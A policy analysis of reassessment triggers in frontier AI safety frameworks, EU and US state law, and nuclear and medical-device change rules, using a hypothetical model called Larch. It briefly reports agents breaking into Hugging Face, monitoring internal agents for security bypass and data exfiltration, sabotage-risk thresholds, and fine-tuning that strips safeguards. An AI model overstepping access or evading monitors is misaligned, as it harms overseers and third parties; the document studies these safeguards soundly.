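| The filter comes off for vetted users | Not named; depends on "significant" | Allows exemptions for trusted users | The remaining protections must be sufficient |
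| The vetted group grows a hundredfold | No number; advisory group decides doubtful cases | No number; the next Risk Report is the regular check | No number |
| An internal agent gets access to the company's code | Depends on "significant" and on the agent's abilities | Access to sensitive assets is part of a threshold | Covers external release only |
| The company publishes the weights | Named as an example; testers should fine-tune the model | Would remove protections that Anthropic promises to maintain | No release without strong evidence |

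Fine-tuning is a fairly clear case under OpenAI's framework, whose exemption for fine-tuned models doesn't apply because Larch is above the High threshold. The company could reasonably keep the old report if the original testers had fine-tuned Larch in many ways and shown that an outside filter still stopped misuse. Otherwise, it should write a new one.

Anthropic's text is more specific about vetted users. Its ASL-3 protections include filters and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, so the policy provides for removing the filter for approved chemists. OpenAI would have to ask whether the change was significant, and could then defend it by arguing that the people with access would not misuse the model. Neither text specifies how much evidence of trustworthiness is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this among other complaints.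 It considers version 2 clearly better than the first but "underspecified", and notes that the sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance.

Without a numerical threshold for reassessment, the vetted group can grow a lot between reports. Suppose it doubles every month. If nothing triggers an off-cycle update, a company that follows Anthropic's schedule could publish one Risk Report when the group has 500 members and the next six months later, when it has 32,000. OpenAI's rule could trigger a reassessment much earlier, because a safeguards report written for 500 people stops being reasonably applicable at some point as the group grows. But the rule doesn't require anyone to decide in advance where that point is.

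Anthropic's policy has an advantage with the internal agent because one of its thresholds takes access into account. The threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. If Larch already meets the other conditions, access to the company's code could take it over the threshold without any change in the model. Anthropic would respond by describing the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's monitoring in a Risk Report. The policy doesn't define "extensive", so the company must still decide whether access to one repository is enough or whether the threshold requires access to most of the code.

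OpenAI's framework covers an internal agent if it represents a substantial increase in what AI systems can do. Giving an old agent new permissions doesn't meet that test, although it might count as a significant change in the agent's deployment conditions. If an agent has High ability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale" internal use, but the framework doesn't define how many employees or agents count as large-scale.

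OpenAI's practice is now stricter than this text. In November, OpenAI wrote that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Employees can give these models access to OpenAI's code, Slack messages and internal infrastructure. The monitors check for attempts to bypass security limits or send sensitive data out of the company. OpenAI's new safety review for moves between stages might not cover this case, because Larch is already in internal use.

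The need for a review is clearest in the frameworks when a company publishes a model's weights. OpenAI names this case explicitly. Anthropic promises to maintain filters and protections against theft for models like Larch, which it can't do for weights that anyone may download. Meta would allow external release if it had what it judged to be "strong additional evidence" that attacks couldn't undo the protections. For published weights, that evidence would have to cover fine-tuning by people with plenty of time and no supervision.

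### How the frameworks change

A trigger is a weak commitment if the company can remove it without telling anyone. Zhu tried to measure how often this happens by comparing 12 pairs of successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Zhu recorded 710 commitments and marked a change as material if it altered who had to act, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what a result would lead to.

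The next step was to ask whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each change. Three cases show how this works:

- **Announced:** Meta's changelog stated that its response to a model at the high risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partially announced:** Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting" how often it would discuss its framework, but not that the interval had doubled.
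- **Silent:** OpenAI's list of twelve changes in version 2 didn't mention the new exemption for models that it fine-tunes or compresses.

Eight of the 12 pairs had such an account. Zhu excluded the other four from this calculation because they were xAI revisions, and xAI published no account for any of them. The eight remaining pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict count treats both groups as not fully identified, which gives a rate of (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%. The lenient count includes only the silent changes and gives 30%.

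For triggers and thresholds alone, the strict rate was 60% and the lenient rate 18%. Companies thus usually indicated that something in this part of the framework had changed, but often didn't say what. Google DeepMind, for example, said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it made one of them less precise by replacing AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates".

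Other companies also removed numerical thresholds. xAI had required its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. In June 2026, it replaced this with a general criterion of whether each risk is acceptable. The change removed a definite limit that outsiders could check, although the limit was lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

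Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If 173 new commitments are counted as changes too, the share falls to about 48%. The 75% also includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and without these it is 70%. The companies loosened many existing commitments, but it is harder to say whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker, because a minor reporting duty counts the same in these figures as a promise to stop training.

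Companies identified weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict count, 70% of the weakenings were not fully identified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%. This suggests that companies were more likely to describe weakenings vaguely, but not much more likely to leave them out. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

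The procedure behind these numbers has limits. Zhu alone designed the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. Language models did the other coding, and no second person checked it independently. All the models were versions of Claude, so Anthropic's products helped assess Anthropic's policy along with its competitors'. The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a company had announced it. On that question, two models added as coders scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tentative conclusions usually require at least 0.667.

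The lenient rate was especially sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, 49% of the changed sections contain no fully announced change. The examples are more certain than any of these rates, because a reader can compare the old and new wording directly.

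Redlines partly solve the problem of incomplete revision summaries. Zhu found that the redline for Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the accompanying summaries missed two, including a change to when an internal model must appear in a Risk Report. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from 2.2 to 3.0. European and Californian rules now require companies to explain their revisions, but not to identify each changed commitment.

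A company can change its framework's text without changing the version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a file that had the same version number but different wording. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the best existing ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so it no longer covered a model that only equalled them. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a trigger should keep a dated copy of the text.

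*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., December 2025) scored the content of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a company is reckless. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already present in the twelve frameworks. Six of the companies have since published new versions, so their scores apply to the older ones.

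### Why companies loosen their rules

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because it can't control the total risk from AI by itself. Version 2.2 committed it to pause training if a new model needed stronger security than the company had in place. Anthropic now argues that such a pause could make the world less safe if competitors kept going. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and a careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

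It has kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. In version 3.0, for example, it promised to delay development when necessary if it had a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody else would soon build a comparable model. It would also follow its stricter recommendations if it were confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

The argument depends on how much a pause would achieve. If a competitor is a month behind, a six-month pause by the leader delays dangerous capabilities by only one month. The pause may still prevent harm from the leader's own model and make it easier for governments or other companies to act. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

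GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't meet. It also welcomes the greater transparency of the Risk Reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries most that other companies will use v3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

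The collective-action argument is a reasonable case against an unconditional promise to stop for as long as it takes, but a much weaker one against fixed reassessment triggers. A two-week review doesn't let a competitor take the lead, especially if existing users keep their access during it. Anthropic could promise to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute and still be free to continue training. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 also suggest that a leading company can stop some work for days or weeks without waiting for others to agree, although they don't show that it could stop for a year without falling behind.

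OpenAI's framework has a narrower clause about rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

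These conditions partly address the objection that companies will copy the least careful of them, because OpenAI can't let its safeguards fall below its rival's or lower them in secret. However, if the rival has almost no protections, OpenAI could remain "more protective" with very few. The main limit would then be OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk won't increase meaningfully. That judgement is hard to make, as with any moving baseline, and the clause doesn't require an outsider to check it. A better clause would also require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival strengthened its protections or withdrew its model.

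A company may also loosen a rule because it can no longer measure what the rule refers to. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to deal with an unreliable measurement, because it replaced a threshold that was hard to verify with an earlier and simpler one, and the company didn't need to prove that a model was dangerous before doing the extra work.

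On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring every leading developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before it crosses each new capability threshold, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. The first requirement would be that people can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one indicator of general ability alongside other tests. Perplexity is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities, but it doesn't account for who can use the model or what tools the model has.

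## Triggers in law and official guidance

A law can hold competing developers to the same rule, so that none falls behind by stopping to reassess a model. The European and American rules on advanced AI do this only in part, because they name kinds of change that call for a new assessment or report but usually let the company decide whether a particular change is large enough.

### From a light check to a full assessment

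The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet this duty, and its Measure 1.2 describes two levels of assessment.

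Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies run a light check, such as an automated test, at "trigger points". These can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, affordances or the computing power a model uses while answering. The Code gives no numbers, so each company chooses its own trigger points and has to describe and justify them in its safety framework. The company must give the European AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

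The second level is a full assessment. The company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and assesses the risks again. It must do this before the model goes on the EU market, and repeat it if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

Suppose the company behind Larch sets a trigger point at every 10,000 new accounts. At each one, a program sends the filter the same 1,000 dangerous requests. If the filter stops 990, as it did in the original assessment, the check ends. If it stops only 900, then 100 requests get through instead of 10, and the company has to investigate further and carry out a full assessment if the result warrants one. Monitoring after release or a serious incident can lead to a full assessment in the same way.

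Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code covers the Model Report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why it accepts a model's risks. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Examples include further training, new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and new research that casts doubt on the old tests. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would fail, and update the report if any of them occurs.

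Incidents and near misses count as triggers even if they involve another company's similar model. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, every signatory with a similar model had a reason to review its own report.

### The deadlines and who has to meet them

| Event | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately makes a material change to a model and offers the changed version on the market | Full assessment and updated report before the change is available |
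| Something else undermines the explanation | A "reasonable amount of time" after the company learns of it |
| Six months pass, for a company's most capable models | Updated report |
| The company approves an updated report | AI Office gets it within five business days |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | First incident report within five days |
| The model is involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | First incident report within two days |

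The first deadline is the strongest because the company has to finish the risk review before it launches a change, such as giving the public version of Larch internet access.

The Code gives a company five days to report a serious breach but sets no deadline for reconsidering the decision that allowed it. It also doesn't require the company to freeze access in the meantime, although the company must restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, if it finds that the risk is no longer acceptable.

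The six-month rule also has exceptions. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. The second exception doesn't depend on user numbers, so if Larch's users increased a hundredfold while the model stayed the same, the company could skip the scheduled update. It would need a new report only if it judged the change in use to be material.

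The AI Act binds every company that offers such a model in the EU, but the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Even for signatories, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

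The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's "Digital Omnibus" delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but those rules are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

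A provider can contest its model's classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, even though its training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Accepting that argument creates another trigger. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act, the provider must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially. Tying the decision to a record of its grounds makes it easier to tell when to reopen it.

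### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model from the start of its main training run through all later development by its provider. The provider's duty to assess risk therefore continues when it fine-tunes the model. A different rule applies when someone else modifies the model.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

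Removing safeguards takes far less than one-third of the original training compute. The $50 fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a given model, so the attack would have had to be about 600 times larger to reach one-third. The models were too small for the systemic-risk rules to apply, but the proportion shows how far below the threshold a cheap attack can fall.

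Someone who removes the refusals from a large open-weight model and publishes the result would therefore almost certainly stay under the compute threshold. The Commission could still decide that the change in systemic risk was significant, because the compute figure is only indicative. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above the one-third compute threshold. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

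The Commission has good reason to set the threshold high, since a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts shouldn't have to write a report on biological weapons. The guidelines imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the Code requires safeguards that can withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. This approach works fairly well when the provider hosts the fine-tuning and can supervise it. The Commission suggests that in such cases control over the weights may determine who counts as the modifier, so the original provider could remain responsible.

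The rule works badly for published weights because the original provider no longer controls the copies and the person who removed the safeguards has no obligations to the regulator. A rule that also covered anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model without its safeguards would close part of this gap. It would apply to companies and websites that distribute such versions openly, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who modifies a model in private.

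### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

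Large developers must also review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

These internal-use summaries matter because a model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But companies only have to summarise their assessments, so a company that hasn't made a new assessment may have little to send. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't compare them with events. Outsiders can check the 30-day rule more easily, although Zhu's findings on undisclosed revisions suggest that a company's stated reasons may not cover every change.

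New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces an earlier version in full. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

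Both laws depend on what "substantially modified" means. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a framework must cover how the developer decides when a model has been modified enough to require disclosure. SB 53 has the same requirement. The developer therefore writes its own trigger, as under the EU Code, but must publish and follow it.

Wider access to an unchanged model isn't clearly a trigger under either state's law. If the company behind Larch had published a report when it gave the model to 50 vetted firms, it might not have to publish another when it opened the same version to the public. The original report should describe the intended uses and any restrictions, so readers could see that the report no longer matched the product.

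Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, but California's SB 53 does not require them. ZwillGen points out that SB 53 left out the annual third-party audits in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. An auditor could compare a company's published triggers with its internal records and find a review that should have happened but didn't, which outsiders can rarely do.

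### The federal government

The executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for voluntary federal testing of the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Only the release of a new model triggers this testing, so adding tools or users to a released model does not lead to another round.

Thirty days is enough for some useful tests, because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, but it may be too short to fix a serious fault and test the fix. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol lasted only 13 days.

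The binding federal action of that month, the export-control order against Anthropic, wasn't based on any published trigger. The government could act quickly, but Anthropic couldn't have known in advance what finding would force it to withdraw a model.

Congress has considered broader rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a draft dated July 22, excludes risks from information already available in similar form from sources other than foundation models (large general-purpose models). This kind of fixed baseline avoids the slippery slope in marginal risk, because a developer couldn't justify a dangerous new model by pointing to a rival's.

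### Guidance from NIST and ISO

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It advises organisations to plan regular reviews of their risk management, decide how often to hold them and assign responsibility for them. For systems in use, it recommends monitoring plans that include incident response and change management. It doesn't set a review interval or define which changes should prompt a review, so a small company and a leading AI laboratory could both follow it with very different triggers.

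ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An organisation that claims to meet it must assess both AI risks and how its systems could affect people and society, at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur.

Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the ISO standard, and they normally return every year. For organisations that seek a certificate, this makes the standard more demanding than NIST's framework. But an auditor mainly checks that the organisation has a process and follows it. An organisation that counts few changes as "significant" could keep its certificate while reassessing very little.

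Neither document binds a developer by itself, but a contract can make them binding, for example if a hospital buys only from certified suppliers. They also have some indirect force in California. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a framework under SB 53 must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. A company that writes in its framework that it follows ISO's rule on significant changes has made a public commitment that the state can enforce.

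### What each text treats as a change

| Text | Capability | Modification | Access | Incident | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Material change | Covered, before it reaches the market if deliberate | Possible trigger point; material change in use | Covers near misses and similar models | Six months for top models |
| EU guideline on modifiers | Significant change | Over a third of original compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
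| SB 53; RAISE is similar | New frontier model | "Substantially modified" version | First deployment | Report to the state | Yearly framework review; regular internal-use summaries |
| June 2026 order | Most advanced models | Not covered | Release | Not covered | Up to 30 days before release |
| NIST framework | Left to the organisation | Change management | Left to the organisation | Response plan | Interval left to the organisation |
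| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any significant change | Any significant change | Any significant change | Corrective action | Planned intervals |

The EU Code is the only one of these texts that names user access as a possible trigger for testing a model. The lack of such a trigger in the American rules is a serious gap. ISO's wording could cover access, but only if the organisation applying it regards an increase in users as a significant change.

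The California and New York laws require developers to report incidents to the state, while the Code can also require them to reassess the model after an incident.

### METR's model framework and the companies' own documents

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer as a template for real ones, turns the Code's general categories into specific triggers. The developer runs a light check each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of post-training. It also runs one before giving the model to new teams, adding tools, or using the model for significant internal operations, and when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

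Two of these triggers, giving a model to another team and adding a tool, cover changes that the other texts often miss. The first changes who has access inside the company, and the second changes the model's affordances before any customer sees it. The compute trigger, a doubling of effective compute, is also stricter than Anthropic's old fourfold rule, since at a steady growth rate effective compute doubles in half the time it takes to quadruple.

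An earlier METR draft lists "Reassessment for material changes" as a separate part, while the November 2025 version includes the rule in the part on timing. The rule calls for a full assessment after a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies, configuration or affordances, or in the assumptions behind the decision to accept its risk. Including those assumptions is valuable because it covers changes outside the model, such as a discovery that vetted users have been sharing accounts.

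METR doesn't claim that the framework would make risk acceptable or that it is what METR would recommend if there were no legal requirements. The framework leaves a blank where the developer should justify its trigger points. This justification is probably the hardest part to write, because the developer would have to show why a check at every doubling is frequent enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a compliance document alongside their main safety framework. OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. The document covers harmful manipulation, which is not a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the legal rules seem to have widened the list of risks the company publicly addresses. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect,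 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document.

A company with two documents can promise more than the law requires without making every internal rule a legal duty. Readers have to check which document contains a trigger, because California can require a company to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, but a trigger that appears only in a voluntary policy would probably be harder to enforce.

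### Cost, vagueness and enforcement

Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it put a heavier burden on companies that sign, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The concern has some merit, because a company that improves its model every two weeks would need 26 assessments a year, each before launch, if every improvement counted as material.

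The Code limits this burden by letting companies reuse any part of an old assessment that still applies and automate light checks, and by letting smaller companies give less detail. For a small update, the extra work may be a few tests and a page of explanation. But the rule gives companies a reason to call their updates immaterial, so the AI Office should sometimes ask for the evidence for an update that didn't lead to a new report.

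Vague words like "materially" and "substantially" can cover changes that no legislator foresaw, while fixed numbers go out of date. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous later and require further legislation. The Commission can adjust its 10²⁵ threshold as technology changes.

However, vague words make it hard to show that a company has broken a rule. Axel Voss and other members of the European Parliament objected that the Code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. A good compromise is to keep the general word in the law and require each company to define it in advance, as the Code and both state laws partly do. This helps only if the definitions are specific. For example, defining a substantial modification as one that "meaningfully changes the risk" would still be vague.

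The threat of penalties may even discourage precise promises, because regulators can prove a breach much more easily when a promise is specific. Regulators could counter this by rejecting definitions that an outsider couldn't apply.

The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies to enforce the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to use its formal powers when these discussions are not enough. Discussions can fix a problem faster than a court case, and the regulator may learn more from engineers who aren't preparing a legal defence. But without published decisions, other companies don't find out what the Office considers material, and the public can't tell whether it has been strict.

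The penalties also differ in size. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer. A delayed launch could easily cost such a company more than the fine, so publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

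The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. But a company that expects a court or Congress to overturn these laws has less reason to build its review process around them.

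## Writing triggers into an access decision

A company can write the conditions for reopening an approval into the approval itself, so it doesn't need a law to set them. US regulators already use this approach for nuclear plants and medical devices. Their rules separate future changes that an approval covers from those that need a new approval.

### Changing a nuclear plant

A US nuclear plant's licence is based on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets the operator make some changes without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

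The operator first checks whether the proposal affects how the plant performs or controls its functions, or an evaluation showing that it can perform them. If so, and if the change wouldn't alter the technical specifications in the licence, the operator considers eight questions. Would the change:

1. make a known accident more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
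3. make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material?
8. depart from the report's methods of evaluation?

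If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment before it makes the change. If every answer is no, it can go ahead, but it must record its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

Suppose an operator wants to replace two cooling pumps. The new pumps move the same amount of water and fail less often, so the answers to the first four questions are no. However, one program controls both new pumps, while the old ones had separate switches. If the report considered only one pump failing at a time, it doesn't cover the result of a software fault that stops both. In that case, the operator needs approval, even though each new pump is more reliable.

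The fifth and sixth questions would be useful for AI models too. Before estimating the risk of giving Larch internet access, its developer could ask whether the connection makes possible a kind of harm that the old assessment didn't consider. But a general-purpose model has no comparable list of known accidents, so a reviewer could call almost any new use a new type of harm or fit it under "misuse", depending on how strict they are.

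The nuclear rule also applies only when the operator proposes a change, but someone outside an AI company can make its model more dangerous by publishing a new prompting method. And the operator compares each change with a report that already includes earlier changes made under the rule, so a series of minimal increases in risk could add up.

### Agreeing on changes to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

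- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA's August 2025 edition recommends the same three parts. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change without a new submission if it follows the protocol. The manufacturer usually needs a new submission for a significant change that isn't in the plan, or for a listed change that it can't test as the protocol specifies.

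One of the FDA's invented examples is a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions. The manufacturer tested it with one camera, and its plan allows other devices whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two smartphones after showing that the program works equally well on them. The manufacturer needs a new submission to use a heat-sensing camera because the plan doesn't mention that technology.

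It also needs a new submission to offer the program directly to patients. The program would analyse the lesions much as before, but the FDA considers that the new users would introduce many risks the plan doesn't address. AI developers face similar access decisions, where a change of users can invalidate an assessment of the same model.

The FDA's approach also limits gradual drift. Some devices reach the market by comparison with an older device. If the older device has changed under its plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new submission.

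The comparison with general-purpose models is weakest on testing. The maker of the skin program can compare the program's results with known diagnoses, but no single test covers everything people might do with Larch. None of the FDA's six example devices involves deliberate misuse, and none of the changes depends on the number of users. The FDA also recommends that plans contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. An AI company could meet this standard for a replacement filter by requiring it to block at least as many of the same 1,000 requests as the old one, but "improvements to the model" would be too broad.

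### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case also covers changes that nobody proposed. It attaches measurements to the safety case's claims and assumptions, so that a change in a measurement shows which claims to re-examine. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* described the approach with an example from aviation, and Carlan and co-authors proposed it for advanced AI in 2024.

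*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the metric is measured. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. If the target is at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations, the metric is the number of departures, the threshold is one, and the exposure is a million operations.

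An indicator based on rare accidents gives a slow and unreliable warning. If aircraft left the runway three times as often as the target allows, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing it happen at most once in a million operations. Denney and Pai also attach indicators to the barriers that prevent accidents, for example by counting how often the neural network fails to disengage when it should. These failures should be more common than accidents, so they can give an earlier warning.

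People may relax the barriers gradually. For example, staff might delay disengagement so that aircraft spend less time on the runway. If no accident follows, the delay looks safe, although the risk is higher than the approved level. Denney and Pai call this practical drift. An AI company could drift in the same way if its staff checked new users slightly less carefully each month and saw no misuse.

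For Larch's vetted users, one chain from claim to action might look like this:

| Claim | Assumption | Indicator | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people with access are unlikely to misuse Larch | Only vetted people use the accounts | In a monthly check of 200 accounts, unvetted people are using at least three | Stop opening accounts and re-examine every claim that relies on vetting |

Several claims may rely on the same assumption. If colleagues share a login, the company can't be sure who made a dangerous request, which also weakens its claims about monitoring. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls the spread of such consequences a "ripple effect" and notes that it is hard to trace through poorly structured documents.

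The indicator shows where to look, but it doesn't measure how much the risk has increased. Denney and Pai address this by linking their indicators to a model of how runway accidents happen. AI companies have much less reliable models of misuse, so a reviewer has to judge how serious the change is. Practical applications of dynamic safety cases are also scarce, according to *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies them to robots that work alongside people.

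### A decision record for Larch

Suppose 50 vetted security organisations, with 1,000 accounts between them, use a version of Larch that refuses fewer requests than the public one. The product team wants to admit 5,000 organisations, with 100,000 accounts, and let them fine-tune Larch on the company's servers.

The old approval assumed that Larch had no internet access and that customers couldn't fine-tune it. The company found no attempts at misuse during the first six months. In its tests, one harmful request in ten got past the refusals and the filter. After staff fine-tuned Larch on examples they had inspected, four in ten got through.

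The assessors guess that the user of one account in 2,000 will make a harmful attempt during the next six months. The company accepts at most 10 expected successes in that time. Multiplying the number of accounts by the share of harmful users and the chance that safeguards fail gives these estimates:

| Conditions | Accounts | Chance that safeguards fail | Expected harmful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
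| Existing access | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 organisations, no fine-tuning | 100,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 50 organisations, fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 organisations, fine-tuning | 100,000 | 0.4 | 20 |

Either change alone stays within the limit, but together they reach twice the limit. If two teams assessed the changes separately, the company could approve both without anyone seeing the problem.

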